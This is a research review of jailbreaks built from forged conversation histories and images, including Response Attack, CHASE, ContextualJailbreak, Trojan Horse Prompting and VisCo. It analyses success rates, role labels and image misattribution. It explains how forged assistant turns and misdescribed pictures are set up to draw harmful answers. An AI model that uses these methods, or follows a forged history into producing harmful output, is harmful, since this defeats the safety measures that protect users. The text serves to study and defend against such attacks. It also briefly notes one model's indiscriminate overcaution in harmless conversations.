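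The prediction about flagrant replies fits the results less well. In the table above, for histories without an opening request, the attack succeeded 75.6% of the time when the auxiliary model wrote the forged reply from the reworded request, and 60.6% when it wrote the reply from the original request. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the second kind of reply higher toxicity scores. Under the simple model of in-context learning, these more toxic replies should have had a stronger effect, because they were stronger evidence that the assistant is permissive.

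GPT-4.1 fell from 82.0% to 50.5%, while QwQ-32B fell only from 82.5% to 81.5%. Some models seem to become more guarded when they detect harm anywhere in the conversation, including in replies attributed to them. An effective forged history therefore has to be harmful enough to steer the next answer but mild enough not to put the model on guard.

### Histories borrowed from a weaker model

CHASE gets its histories from another model. Hao and colleagues first carry out a real multi-turn attack on Qwen1.5-72B, which they chose because attacks succeeded on it most often among eight candidates. They then present the resulting conversation to the target model as if the target had written Qwen's replies. The history has four user messages and four replies, and the last request is a fixed closing message that refers to the conversation without naming the topic.

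The attacker can prepare up to six such conversations for each request and tries the successful ones in turn. On AdvBench, success ranged from 81.0% on Llama-3.2-3B to 98.3% on GPT-3.5, with 95.2% on GPT-4o. When Hao and colleagues sent the same requests directly, no model complied more than 1.3% of the time. All seven target models are from 2024 or earlier. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4 scored it 3 or higher out of 5, a separate classifier flagged it, and at least three of five human specialists agreed. Response Attack used only one judge model, but with a stricter cut-off.

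Hao and colleagues attribute these results to the models' tendency to stay coherent with earlier turns, but one of their experiments shows the limits of that tendency. They kept the transfer step but generated the histories with two other published attack methods. On GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 95.2% to 60.8% with one method and 21.9% with the other. After reading the outputs, they concluded that the substitute histories were obviously harmful and that, despite this tendency, the target models still refused what they recognized as harmful.

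That agrees with the result for blunter replies in Response Attack, but it is weaker evidence because the histories differed in more than tone. The method behind the larger drop uses a single turn and disguises the request by breaking up its words, so it probably left a shorter and stranger history than CHASE's four exchanges. CHASE also has no run that removes only the history. The direct requests that scored near zero lacked both the history and the closing message, which includes an instruction not to refuse, so the message may account for part of the gap between 1% and 95%.

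The target models in these attacks appear to write harmful text of their own rather than simply repeat what is in the history, as one would expect if the history sets a direction for the answer. Repetition would still be a failure to refuse, but it would give the attacker nothing new. Hao and colleagues had GPT-4 score both the histories and the answers, and on AdvBench the answers were slightly more harmful, by 0.12 to 0.29 points. Miao and colleagues measured how many word sequences GPT-4o's answers shared with the forged replies. On BLEU-4, a standard overlap score that runs from 0 to 1, the answers scored 0.11 after a full reply and 0.08 after an outline, though they warn that a paraphrase would also score low.

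### The same request with and without a history

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) compares the same final request with and without the turns before it, which neither Response Attack nor CHASE does. Its program searches for effective forged dialogues by generating new ones from those that have scored well, with up to 100 attempts for each of 50 HarmBench requests. The researchers targeted four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, and the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss. They then analyzed the components of the attacks.

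The final request alone drew a seriously harmful answer, one that scored at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, in 37.5% of cases on average. With the earlier material placed in front of it in the same message, the figure was 73.5%. With that material laid out as separate turns, it was 97.5%. The step from 37.5% to 73.5% is the cleanest estimate available of what the content contributes, since the role labels can't explain it. (Response Attack lost only about four points when its three pieces went into one message.)

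The estimate is probably too high, because the search selected whole dialogues that worked and did not favor final requests that would work alone. Those final requests also appear to be reworded versions of the originals. The larger gpt-oss model refused every plain request from the benchmark, but it gave seriously harmful answers to 48% of the final requests when they were sent without the history. As in Response Attack, part of the success does not depend on the history.

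Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took 40 of the most harmful attacks they had found against the larger gpt-oss model and sent them unchanged to more recent commercial systems. The attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Contextual priming therefore still affects models newer than those of 2024. Coherence can't by itself explain the gap between these systems, because every language model learns to continue text. The gap presumably comes from how the companies train their models to resist the pull, or from filters around the models.

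### The same pull without an attacker

If earlier content steers later answers in general, the effect should also appear in conversations where nothing is forged. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model for its position on a question, had it carry out a longer activity, then asked the question again. They use "belief" to mean only the answer the model states and, measured separately, what it chooses to do when given a task.

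In one experiment, two models debated moral dilemmas and whether to answer borderline safety queries. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120B each in about a quarter. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts and information, the figure rose to 72.7%. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while the models' choices of action kept shifting as the conversation got longer.

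Reading had a smaller effect. Geng and colleagues gave models up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures and asked them survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Stated positions changed in 6.7% to 27.2% of cases, most often for Grok 4. When the models did their own web research instead, the range was 1.7% to 10.8%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate after web research, even though it moved so much in debate. This suggests that its answers don't vary much at random, at least on the survey questions.

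Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific information or the general drift of a text changed the models' answers. They blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey topic and let the models read the rest. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90.0% of cases after reading the full text and in 83.3% to 90.0% with sentences missing. They conclude that the broader framing matters more than the relevant facts, but their reverse test makes this less certain. When Grok 4 read only the relevant sentences, it still changed its answer in 76.7% to 90.0% of cases. For this model, either the facts or the framing alone seems to have been enough. The test used only ten survey topics and six texts, and DeepSeek V3.1 shifted too little for its results to settle the question.

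The study shows that earlier turns can pull a model's answer along without a forged history or a malicious user. However, the models in these debates wrote their own turns, and changing an opinion on gun control is very different from giving a harmful answer. The pull can also lead away from compliance. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the borderline safety queries and defended its refusal in the debate, which made it more likely to persuade the other model that the query was harmful.

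## Whether the model believes it wrote the forged replies

Contextual priming attributes a forged reply's influence to its content. Duan and Qian, whose Trojan Horse Prompting attack forges messages from an image-generating Gemini model, attribute it to the role label instead. Their asymmetric safety alignment hypothesis is that training teaches a model to guard against harmful content from users but not under its own label, so it accepts a forged reply as readily as its own words. If they are right, the same reply should influence the model less when it appears to come from someone else.

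"Believes" is a loose term for what researchers can test. They can ask a model whether it wrote a reply, look for signs of authorship in its internal activations, or check whether its behavior changes depending on who supposedly wrote the reply, and these tests often give conflicting results.

### A policy that training leaves out

Duan and Qian describe the asymmetry with two conditional policies, where a policy is the probability of a kind of response given a kind of input. Post-training rewards the first:

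$$\Pr(\text{refusal} \mid \text{role} = \text{user},\ \text{content is harmful})$$

The second policy would have the model correct a harmful message that carries its own label but that it never wrote:

$$\Pr(\text{self-correction} \mid \text{role} = \text{assistant},\ \text{content is harmful},\ \text{content} \notin \text{real history})$$

Duan and Qian argue that training doesn't teach the model to doubt assistant messages, because the training data contains only good ones. They compare the result to source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where it came from.

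This is plausible, and it fits how post-training typically scores only the final response. But no training could teach the second policy exactly as written. A chat model's only record of the conversation is the transcript it receives, so it can't check the last condition. It could learn a substitute, such as correcting harmful assistant text wherever it appears, which would also help after a mistake the model really made. Some models may have partly learned this already. In Response Attack, Miao and colleagues had much less success on GPT-4.1 with a blunter forged reply, so that model evidently doesn't accept everything under the assistant label.

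Duan and Qian offer little evidence of their own. They claim in the abstract that their attack succeeds significantly more often than established attacks that work through the user's message, but their results section contains a few sample images and no success rates. The discussion section consists of the words "Work in progress". They also promise ablations that isolate the mechanism, but report none. The paper's public record lists only one version, from July 2025. A copy with a title page dated September 2025 has the same gaps.

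Even a full set of success rates might not have tested the hypothesis. The other attacks differ in wording as well as role, so either difference could explain a higher success rate.

### What the label adds

Miao and colleagues made a more useful comparison by sending the three pieces of Response Attack (the opening request, the forged reply and the follow-up) in three formats. One used proper role labels. The other two put everything in a single user message, one with the roles written out as ordinary words and the other with no roles. The table shows the success rates with one attempt per request.

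| Target model | Proper role labels | Roles written out in one message | No roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.5% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.5% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.0% | 58.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.5% | 66.0% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama version) | 82.0% | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.0% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
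| Average | 78.7% | 74.6% | 74.8% |

Proper labels added an average of 4.1 points over written-out roles and 3.9 over no roles. If trust in the assistant label accounted for that whole difference, it would explain about one success in twenty. It probably accounts for less, since three pieces of text run together in one message may also be harder for a model to process than a normal conversation.

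Labels added 10 to 13 points on GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B but slightly lowered the rate on QwQ-32B. The rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 requests per model. With 200 requests, a difference of up to eight or nine points on one model could be chance, so only GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B show a fairly clear effect.

Other models may depend on role labels much more. In *CoBia*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025) forged text conversations in which the assistant had already made a biased claim about a social group, then asked a question that invited another. They presented each conversation once with role labels and once as a single user message without them. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a biased answer 46.3% of the time with labels and 16.1% without. Removing the labels also lowered Mistral-7B's rate from 33.2% to 13.2%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 57.4% to 72.4%.

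A language model judged those answers, and the results depend on which model is used. IBM's Granite Guardian, a model that detects risky content, flagged only 7.1% of Phi-4's answers with labels and 4.4% without. The gap was still large for Mistral-7B, at 22.3% with labels and 7.1% without.

Two results from earlier sections also suggest that labels can matter. ContextualJailbreak succeeded more often with its forged material in separate turns than in one message, but rearranging dialogues that a search had selected could have lowered the success rate regardless of labels. Kaya and colleagues' water-bottle shop is stronger evidence, because there the same words worked more often as a forged assistant message than as a user message. However, a model may enforce a provider's safety rules differently from a shop's.

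None of these comparisons involved images. A forged text reply still reads like an assistant's writing when it is moved to a user message, but a forged picture moved the same way looks like the user's upload rather than the model's earlier work. The role label might therefore matter more for pictures than the four-point average suggests.

### How a model tells who is speaking

Ye and colleagues give a reason to doubt the format comparison's assumption that removing the label also removes the apparent author. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool output, and the private reasoning that some models write before answering. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify from a model's internal activations which tags surrounded each token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only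 how the tags affected the activations.

On real conversations, the probe responded to much more than tags. In a short exchange about gardening, it gave gpt-oss-20b's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. That figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. In the latter case, the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of being user text. The model's activations evidently depended far more on how the text was written than on how it was labeled.

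Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations between people and chatbots. Text in a user's style scored 76% to 88% as user text even inside tool tags, and at most 20% as tool output. Passages also scored lower as system messages the later they appeared, and inserting system tags did not change this.

Stating plainly who is speaking also had an effect. The researchers hid one command in web pages, framing it in 212 ways. Framings that declared the command came from the user were 24% of the total but made up the entire top 5% by user score. Across 1,000 attempts on an agent, the command succeeded 2% of the time when its user score was lowest and 70% when it was highest. The success rate of the researchers' own attack, which imitates a model's private reasoning, fell from 61% to 10% when a rewrite removed the characteristic style.

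Accurate role labels may not fully protect a service from forged replies. Someone who forges a history through an API can write replies in the assistant's style and label them as the assistant's. A customer who pastes an invented dialogue into a shop's chat box controls only the words, but the model may still represent the invented replies as an assistant's, even under a user label.

It also weakens the upper limit from the format comparison. Another language model wrote the forged replies in Response Attack, presumably in a chatbot's usual style. The target model may have taken them for assistant text in all three formats. If so, any trust that came with the style would have helped the attack equally each time. The four points are therefore an upper limit on what the label adds, but not on what a mistaken impression of authorship adds.

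It is less certain that models have that impression. The probe detects a role, and a model can represent text as an assistant's without representing it as its own. Ye and colleagues say they found similar patterns for the other roles in the gardening conversation, but their larger tests cover user text, reasoning and system messages. They tested four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. The water-bottle results also suggest that style isn't the only factor, since changing only the label made models act on the same words.

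### Asking the model

The simplest test is to ask the model whether it wrote the replies, as Wei and colleagues did with ChatGPT. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied the question systematically in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless preferences so that they wouldn't mistake a refusal to continue for recognition of a forgery.

The researchers first found questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, consistently preferred indie games to blockbusters. They then forged an earlier turn in which the model chose blockbusters, had the user ask for a final answer, and recorded whether it went back to indie games. Separately, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted.

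Opus 4.5 flagged about 9% of forged turns that contradicted its preference, and it never flagged an untouched one. The 9% includes the 4% of cases in which it flagged the forgery but went along with it anyway. In another 28%, it returned to its usual preference without flagging anything, and in the remaining 63% or so, it did neither. Across the models and types of tampering in the study, the ability to spot inserted text was almost uncorrelated with the tendency to resist it (0.08).

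Flagging and resisting inserted reasoning also depended on different factors. When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase the reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often but resisted it about as much as before. Resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted the model's preference. In each of the eight models tested, a contradiction multiplied the odds of resistance by at least 6.5. For these questions, the content of a forged turn mattered more than whether the model recognized the turn as foreign. However, choosing between video games is very different from responding to a harmful request, and the model had no safety training relevant to that choice.

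Models can detect tampering better when a prompt helps them. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the cases where researchers had tampered with its reasoning. In a separate test on ordinary chat transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 at telling original turns from replaced ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when researchers just asked for the next turn in a conversation, the models almost never mentioned a replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. This result is probably more relevant, because an attacker has no reason to ask the model to check.

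The answers are also poor evidence of whether a model recognizes its own work. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the programming work that Wang and colleagues showed it, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim work as its own if it had succeeded than if it had failed.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found a similar problem with harmful answers. They wrote the opening words of a reply for ten open-weight models, let each model finish it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed the reply as intended 25.3% of the time on average. That figure may overstate how well they recognised the inserted text, because when a model said it hadn't intended a reply, it mostly gave safety or its refusal rules as the reason.

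The researchers then edited the weights of six models to remove an internal direction associated with refusal. After the edit, the models claimed prefilled replies as their own about as often as ordinary ones. Removing a random direction also reduced the difference in most cases, so refusal is probably not its only source, but it seems to be a large one. When a model disowns a prefilled reply, it may often be because the reply contains something the model would normally refuse to write.

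Whether a model appears to recognize a forgery can also depend on the wording of the question. Qwen3-14B answered that it had intended only 12.7% of these replies, one of the clearest signs of recognition in the study. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with its response, it nearly always answered no, as it did for unaltered replies.

### Changing only the speaker

An experiment must keep the content identical and vary only its apparent author to separate the effect of trust in the speaker from the effect of the content itself. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions. After a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong answer. Half the time the argument had no stated author, and the other half a note told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session.

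The note made all seven models more likely to abandon the correct answer. The average rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. GPT-5.1 went from 23.4% to 30.4%, and Qwen3.5-4B from 64.3% to 83.0%. The smallest increase was half a percentage point, on Llama-3.1-8B, but that model already abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers without the note.

So apparent authorship can make the same words more influential. The effect is modest on most models, and its cause isn't entirely clear. The experiment used an anonymous argument for comparison, so crediting some other named author might also have made the argument more persuasive. The attribution was also a sentence in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a role label.

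*Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) has a method for measuring the effect of labels. It sends the same malicious instruction through a user message and through a tool's output, then subtracts one success rate from the other. The difference would be misleading if the model could take actions in one setting that it couldn't take in the other. For its main measure, the study gives the model the same means of acting in both settings and scores both by the same rule, so that the remaining difference reflects the channel.

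A test for forged histories could combine the two approaches. For each harmful request, the main versions would use the same forged reply and the same final message. The reply would appear either under the assistant label or inside a user message, with a note that credits it to the model, credits it to a different company's model, or names no source. Another version would keep the labels but replace the forged reply with a harmless one of similar length, to measure how much the content contributes. The researchers would also need to repeat everything with the reply rewritten in a different style, because of what Ye and colleagues found.

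The attack's success rate should fall sharply when the same reply is credited to another company's model if asymmetric alignment is the main cause, but hardly change if the main cause is coherence with the content. An unpaired comparison on a single model would need about 1,700 requests per version to reliably detect a gap as small as Response Attack's four points, though repeating the same requests across versions could reduce that number.

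A test on a multimodal model would also have to keep the picture the same, with one set of conversations in which the user supplies the picture and another in which the assistant appears to have made it. Trojan Horse Prompting uses the second kind. Duan and Qian forged such conversations with harmful requests, but they report no matched version in which only the apparent source of the picture or the reply changed. So for images, the hypothesis remains a reasonable guess about training, supported by sample outputs but not by a controlled comparison.

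## What images add to a forged history

An attacker who can invent three rounds of conversation may not need an image. If an image does help, why it helps probably depends on its role in the conversation. The attacker can discuss the image in the invented turns, or use it to supply something the text omits. The attacker can also describe a vague image as showing something it doesn't, or present an image as the model's own earlier work. These uses test different safeguards, so a service that handles one may still miss another.

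### What a picture can do

In the discount-code example, the conversation was about the receipt. Using an image this way mainly strains safety training. Multimodal models are trained heavily to describe pictures helpfully, while much of their training to refuse comes from text. A dialogue about a picture may therefore resemble the training examples in which a helpful description was the right answer. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work, VLGuard, which found that safety alignment was weaker for image inputs.

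Chen and colleagues also tested, without any invented dialogue, whether a picture works better when it fits the request. Their attack pictures were grids of twelve tiles. Three tiles contained pieces of the request as text, and nine showed scenes generated to match it. When they swapped in scenes generated for other requests, the success rate fell from 29% to 17% on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, but did not change significantly on the other four models. Matching scenes therefore seem to have helped on one model, although the mismatched scenes were themselves harmful and may have prompted extra refusals.

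A picture can also carry part of the meaning, which makes text filtering harder. Suppose someone uploads a photo of three houseplants and asks how often to water the one on the left. A filter that reads only the text can't identify the plant, and one that checks only the photo doesn't have the question. Duan and Qian note in their review of earlier attacks that a picture and a text can each be harmless when their combination isn't, and that separate filters then pass both.

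The crudest way to hide a request in a picture is to write the whole request there, as an attack called FigStep does. Chen and colleagues found that FigStep succeeded on no more than 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on 73% of requests to GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. Moving words into a picture no longer hides them from every model. A picture of an object is harder to screen because the filter has to identify which object the text refers to and why that matters.

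Misattribution instead uses the forged turns to assert what an ambiguous image shows. A blurred brown shape could be a loaf of bread or a stone. If the forged turns call it rye bread and discuss its crust, the user can ask for the recipe as though the user and the model had already agreed on what the picture shows. An image filter has nothing to flag because the picture contains only a brown shape. The false claims are in the text, so a text filter can still detect them.

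Multimodal models sometimes report objects that aren't in a picture, an error researchers call hallucination. In a forged history, the attacker writes the mistaken description instead, and the target model only has to respond as if it were correct.

The last use is to present a picture as the model's own earlier work. For example, a shop might instruct its image assistant never to draw the company mascot. A customer forges an assistant turn that contains a drawing of the mascot, then asks for the same picture with a hat. If the service screens pictures as the model generates them, it will not have checked the forged drawing, because the model didn't generate it. The drawing also makes the request seem routine, which is the purpose Duan and Qian give for fabricated pictures in Trojan Horse Prompting. They report no success rates for this technique, which works only where the interface accepts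 pictures in assistant turns.

Image filters can struggle to detect even pictures made specially for an attack. Chen and colleagues tried to detect the tiles of their attack grids using two simple statistics, pixel variation and compressed file size. A threshold that caught 80% of the attack tiles also flagged 67% of the ordinary photo tiles. A useful filter would have to interpret what the pictures show.

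### How VisCo builds a conversation around a picture

VisCo is the most developed forged-history attack that uses images. Miao and colleagues published it in November 2025 at the natural language processing conference EMNLP. They call their setting "vision-centric", meaning that the picture supplies something the scenario needs, whereas the picture in FigStep only conveys what text could.

*The Plot Twist* (2025) makes a similar distinction between visual attacks. It describes FigStep's picture as a trigger and the picture in another attack, HADES, as a harmful cue, and places VisCo closer to building a whole scene. It also presents its own attack, which sets up a visual story without forged assistant turns. A picture can thus establish a context by itself, which makes it harder to say how much of VisCo's success comes from the pictures and how much from the forgery.

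A VisCo attack consists of three invented rounds of conversation about an image ($N = 3$ in the earlier notation), followed by a final request. An auxiliary model first describes the image, focusing on details relevant to the harmful request. A language model then uses that description to write all three rounds and a draft of the final request. At least one of the invented turns contains some unsafe material. The attacker then rewords the final request, puts the image back into the turns that refer to it, and sends everything to the target in a single pass.

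Miao and colleagues designed four kinds of dialogue. Scenario dialogues invent a shared project around the picture, such as research or a film. Contrasting-perspectives dialogues examine the picture in terms of safety and risk, and introduce the unsafe material under risk. In argument dialogues, the user keeps disputing the invented replies about the picture, and those replies introduce the unsafe material. Misattributed-image dialogues add a generated picture that is vague but on topic, and their invented turns describe it as showing unsafe content that the model has already processed.

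None of VisCo's four designs depends on the model treating a picture as its own output. All four place the target picture and any generated pictures in the user's messages, so VisCo provides little evidence about forged pictures in messages labeled as the assistant's.

### Comparing the four kinds of dialogue

Miao and colleagues tested all four on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of 1,680 requests in 13 categories, each with a related picture. They regenerated some of the pictures because the originals didn't match the requests well. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each kind of dialogue succeeded. The four target models date from 2024 or early 2025.

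| Kind of dialogue | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | InternVL2.5-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misattributed image | 88.0% | 90.8% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Argument | 85.0% | 86.1% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| Scenario | 84.8% | 87.1% | 89.8% | 88.0% |
| Contrasting perspectives | 75.8% | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.2% |

On GPT-4o, the misattributed image succeeded on about 50 more requests than the argument, a gap of three percentage points. The argument succeeded on only three more requests than the scenario, a negligible difference. On a benchmark of this size, the three-point gap is probably too large to be explained by the choice of requests alone. But a language model writes the dialogues differently each time, so rerunning the whole attack could change the figures. Miao and colleagues report one figure per combination with no margin of error, so the size of that change is unknown.

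Misattribution's lead is small but consistent. It came first on all four models here, and first or joint first in 11 of 12 comparisons on two smaller benchmarks with six models each. These results aren't independent confirmations, since the same software wrote the dialogues every time. Miao and colleagues call the four kinds comparable, and they used the argument for their main results. In their appendix, they describe the argument as the most consistently effective, which doesn't match their tables.

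The averages may also understate the differences between the four kinds. A request counts as a success if any of up to five dialogues works, which pushes all the rates toward 100% and leaves almost no room for a difference in some categories. On GPT-4o, every kind succeeded on at least 94% of the requests about political lobbying. But for hate speech, the rate was 74% with a misattributed image, 66% with a scenario, 64% with an argument and 48% with contrasting perspectives. For sexually explicit requests, the argument did best, at 73% compared with 68% for misattribution.

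If misattribution has an advantage, one possible reason is that a vague picture can't contradict the forged turns. A clear photo of a bicycle gives the model evidence against a dialogue that calls it a piano, but a blurred photo doesn't. Miao and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind when they chose ambiguous pictures, but they didn't test the idea by running the same dialogue with a clear, harmless picture.

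The advantage could also come from the text. The forged turns have to spell out what a picture supposedly shows in order to misdescribe it, and they also present it as something the model has already dealt with. Specific content also helped in Response Attack, so a misattributed picture might only be a way to add more such content to the history, in which case the picture's vagueness would matter little.

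An extra picture is a less likely explanation. Misattribution dialogues always include a generated picture and scenario dialogues may include one, while the other two kinds don't need any. But scenarios did no better than arguments on GPT-4o, so an extra picture alone doesn't seem to help much.

The low result for contrasting perspectives is easier to explain. Part of that dialogue discusses the picture in terms of safety, so the history contains both cautious and risky material. If a model tends to continue in the direction of the conversation, it could follow either. This is also a guess, but the gap to the other kinds was 9 to 12 points on GPT-4o, which is large enough to need an explanation.

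### The missing text-only comparison

None of these figures measures how much the pictures contribute. Measuring that would require sending the same dialogue to the same model with captions in place of the images, which Miao and colleagues didn't do. Their main ablation drops the invented dialogue, drops the rewording of the final request, or changes the number of rounds. The run without the dialogue keeps only the final request, so it may also have removed the pictures, which are in the earlier turns. If so, its result combines the effect of removing the dialogue with the effect of removing the pictures.

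The paper's appendix contains more benchmarks and the results for the other kinds of dialogue, but it doesn't include a captioned version either. It compares the original MM-SafetyBench pictures with the regenerated ones, and includes a warning that this comparison doesn't isolate how the pictures and the dialogue interact.

The missing text-only version would have been easy to run, because VisCo already makes a copy of each dialogue with captions in place of the images. VisCo uses this copy only so that a text-based helper model can check the wording of the final request. That check would make little sense if the captions didn't preserve most of what the request depends on. So the attack needs the picture's content, but a caption may be enough to supply it.

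Response Attack used no images and did nearly as well as VisCo on GPT-4o, so VisCo's high success rate doesn't show whether images make a forged history more effective. The two attacks also used different requests, so the difference between their success rates doesn't measure what the images add.

It helps to split the picture's contribution into two parts. Let $A_{\text{image}}$, $A_{\text{caption}}$ and $A_{\text{none}}$ be the success rates of the same dialogue with pictures, with captions, and with neither. Then

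$$A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{caption}}) + (A_{\text{caption}} - A_{\text{none}})$$

The difference between captions and nothing measures what the information adds. The difference between images and captions measures what changes when the same information arrives as a picture. Only a difference between images and captions would point to a weakness specific to multimodal models. (No caption is complete, so the split is never perfectly clean.)

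### What other studies have compared

Some studies measure only the total effect of the images. *LLaVAShield* (2025) took 756 unsafe multi-turn dialogues, removed all the pictures, collected new responses and scored them for harm. The number of responses scoring 4 or higher fell from 652 to 411, so the pictures evidently mattered a good deal. But some of the drop may not reflect greater caution, because a model that has to explain a picture it never received may give a useless answer, which also scores low.

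Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding pictures. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark as plain text, as text with an unrelated photo, and as their attack grids. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1.3% of the plain requests, none of those with a photo, and 28.4% of those sent as grids. The photo made little difference on any of the five models, so the presence of a picture alone doesn't seem to stop a model from refusing. However, the grids also replaced the plainly worded request, which the model now had to read from the picture. The increase is therefore an effect of the whole design, including its text.

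In the same study, Chen and colleagues reran VisCo, with success rates of 26% on GPT-4o and 3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results can't show what the invented turns or the pictures added, because the researchers sent each attack as a single user turn and didn't analyze VisCo's conversational structure.

Studies that compare images with captions disagree about which makes models less safe. *SafeMT* (2025) replaced the pictures in MM-SafetyBench, the benchmark that VisCo uses, with detailed descriptions. Every model became safer except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. This is decent evidence that harmful content can get past a model more easily as a picture than as words, at least when a single question accompanies it. Two earlier studies, ECSO and VLSBench, reached the same conclusion.

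*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) found almost none of this benefit. With captions instead of pictures, two small models didn't improve and a third gained about five points. The study tested everyday situations in which the danger lies in a small visual detail, and its explanation is that captions tend to leave such details out. Captions may thus make a model more alert to what they describe but less alert to what they omit, so their effect would depend on the pictures.

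*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It uses three-turn dialogues about 752 photos, in which the harmful purpose either emerges gradually or comes first and is followed by innocent-looking questions. Each dialogue also has a text-only copy that describes the scene instead of referring to the photo. A judge model scored how appropriately each target model handled the unsafe dialogues.

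Two of the three models Liu and colleagues compared, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and Claude Opus 4.5, were more cautious with the photo than with the description. The third, a much smaller LLaVA model, was slightly more cautious with photos when the purpose emerged gradually, but less cautious with them when the user stated it at the start. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models use the picture to respond more carefully. Opus 4.5 also became less helpful in some harmless conversations when given the photo, so some of its extra caution was probably indiscriminate.

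The Llama result is consistent with *SafeMT*, where the same model was the only one that didn't become safer without pictures. Two studies with different designs have now found that the effect of pictures differs between models. A picture doesn't necessarily make an attack on a capable recent model stronger.

Unlike forged histories, these dialogues contain no invented replies in which the assistant has already cooperated. Liu and colleagues scripted the user's turns and tested whether the model notices a harmful purpose. A photo that helps a model recognize danger in an honest conversation could also make a forged reply more convincing, because the reply describes the photo correctly.

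*When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) gave models an image tool to use before they answered an MM-SafetyBench request. Models gave fewer unsafe answers when the tool had returned a picture in the previous turn. When that turn contained only text, they did about as badly as when they answered directly. The earlier turn in this study was normal tool use, though, and nothing in it pushed the model toward compliance.

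Pictures can be more persuasive than words when someone selects them to mislead. *VisualMontage* (2026) tested whether social media feeds made of authentic images could lead AI agents to false conclusions. The feeds succeeded 72% of the time with images alone, 42% with captions alone, and 64% with both, so adding captions to the images weakened the deception. But the captions were the text of the posts and didn't describe the pictures, so the test didn't compare the same information in two forms. The comparison also rests on only 37 feeds, and believing a false story is a different failure from answering a harmful request.

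Rerunning VisCo with captions in place of its images would be more informative than any of these, but it would need two sets of captions. VisCo's own descriptions emphasize whatever in the picture is relevant to the harmful request. They would put into words what the picture might have hidden from a text filter, so the captioned version could fail more often for that reason alone. Neutral captions would avoid this problem but might omit a detail that the final request depends on. The dialogues with misattributed images would be especially interesting to rerun. A neutral caption would describe the brown shape only as brown and blurred, so if the attack still worked as well, its advantage would have to come from the false claims in the text.

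## How often it works, and how to read the figures

VisCo's invented arguments about a picture drew harmful answers to 85.0% of the MM-SafetyBench requests sent to GPT-4o and 91.1% of those sent to Gemini 2.0 Flash, with up to five tries at each request. Miao and colleagues compared this with the benchmark's own attack, which sends each request with a related picture that has a key phrase from the request printed on it. That attack succeeded 22.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 31.1% on Gemini. VisCo's success rate was 56 to 63 percentage points higher on all four models compared.

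GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful and closely matched to the request). A request counted as a success if any of its answers scored 5. The strict cut-off lowers the success rate, but the extra tries raise it, so a single forged history succeeds less often than the reported rate.

Miao and colleagues don't state how many tries the baseline had, but repeating it unchanged would probably have added little. They set the target model's temperature to 0, which makes it pick the most probable token each time, so it gives nearly the same answer to the same input. VisCo benefits from extra tries because each one contains a new dialogue. A fairer comparison would have given the baseline five different versions of each request too.

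VisCo used some regenerated pictures, but better pictures seem to explain little of its lead. Giving the baseline the same pictures raised its success rate only from 22.2% to 23.6% on GPT-4o, and by at most 5.5 points on any model.

On a smaller set of 50 requests, VisCo's lead varied much more between models. With GPT-4o, VisCo succeeded on 76% of requests, compared with 12% for FigStep. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, VisCo succeeded on 86% and FigStep on 64%. FigStep is the simpler attack, but it already worked on most requests with Qwen, which left VisCo less room to do better.

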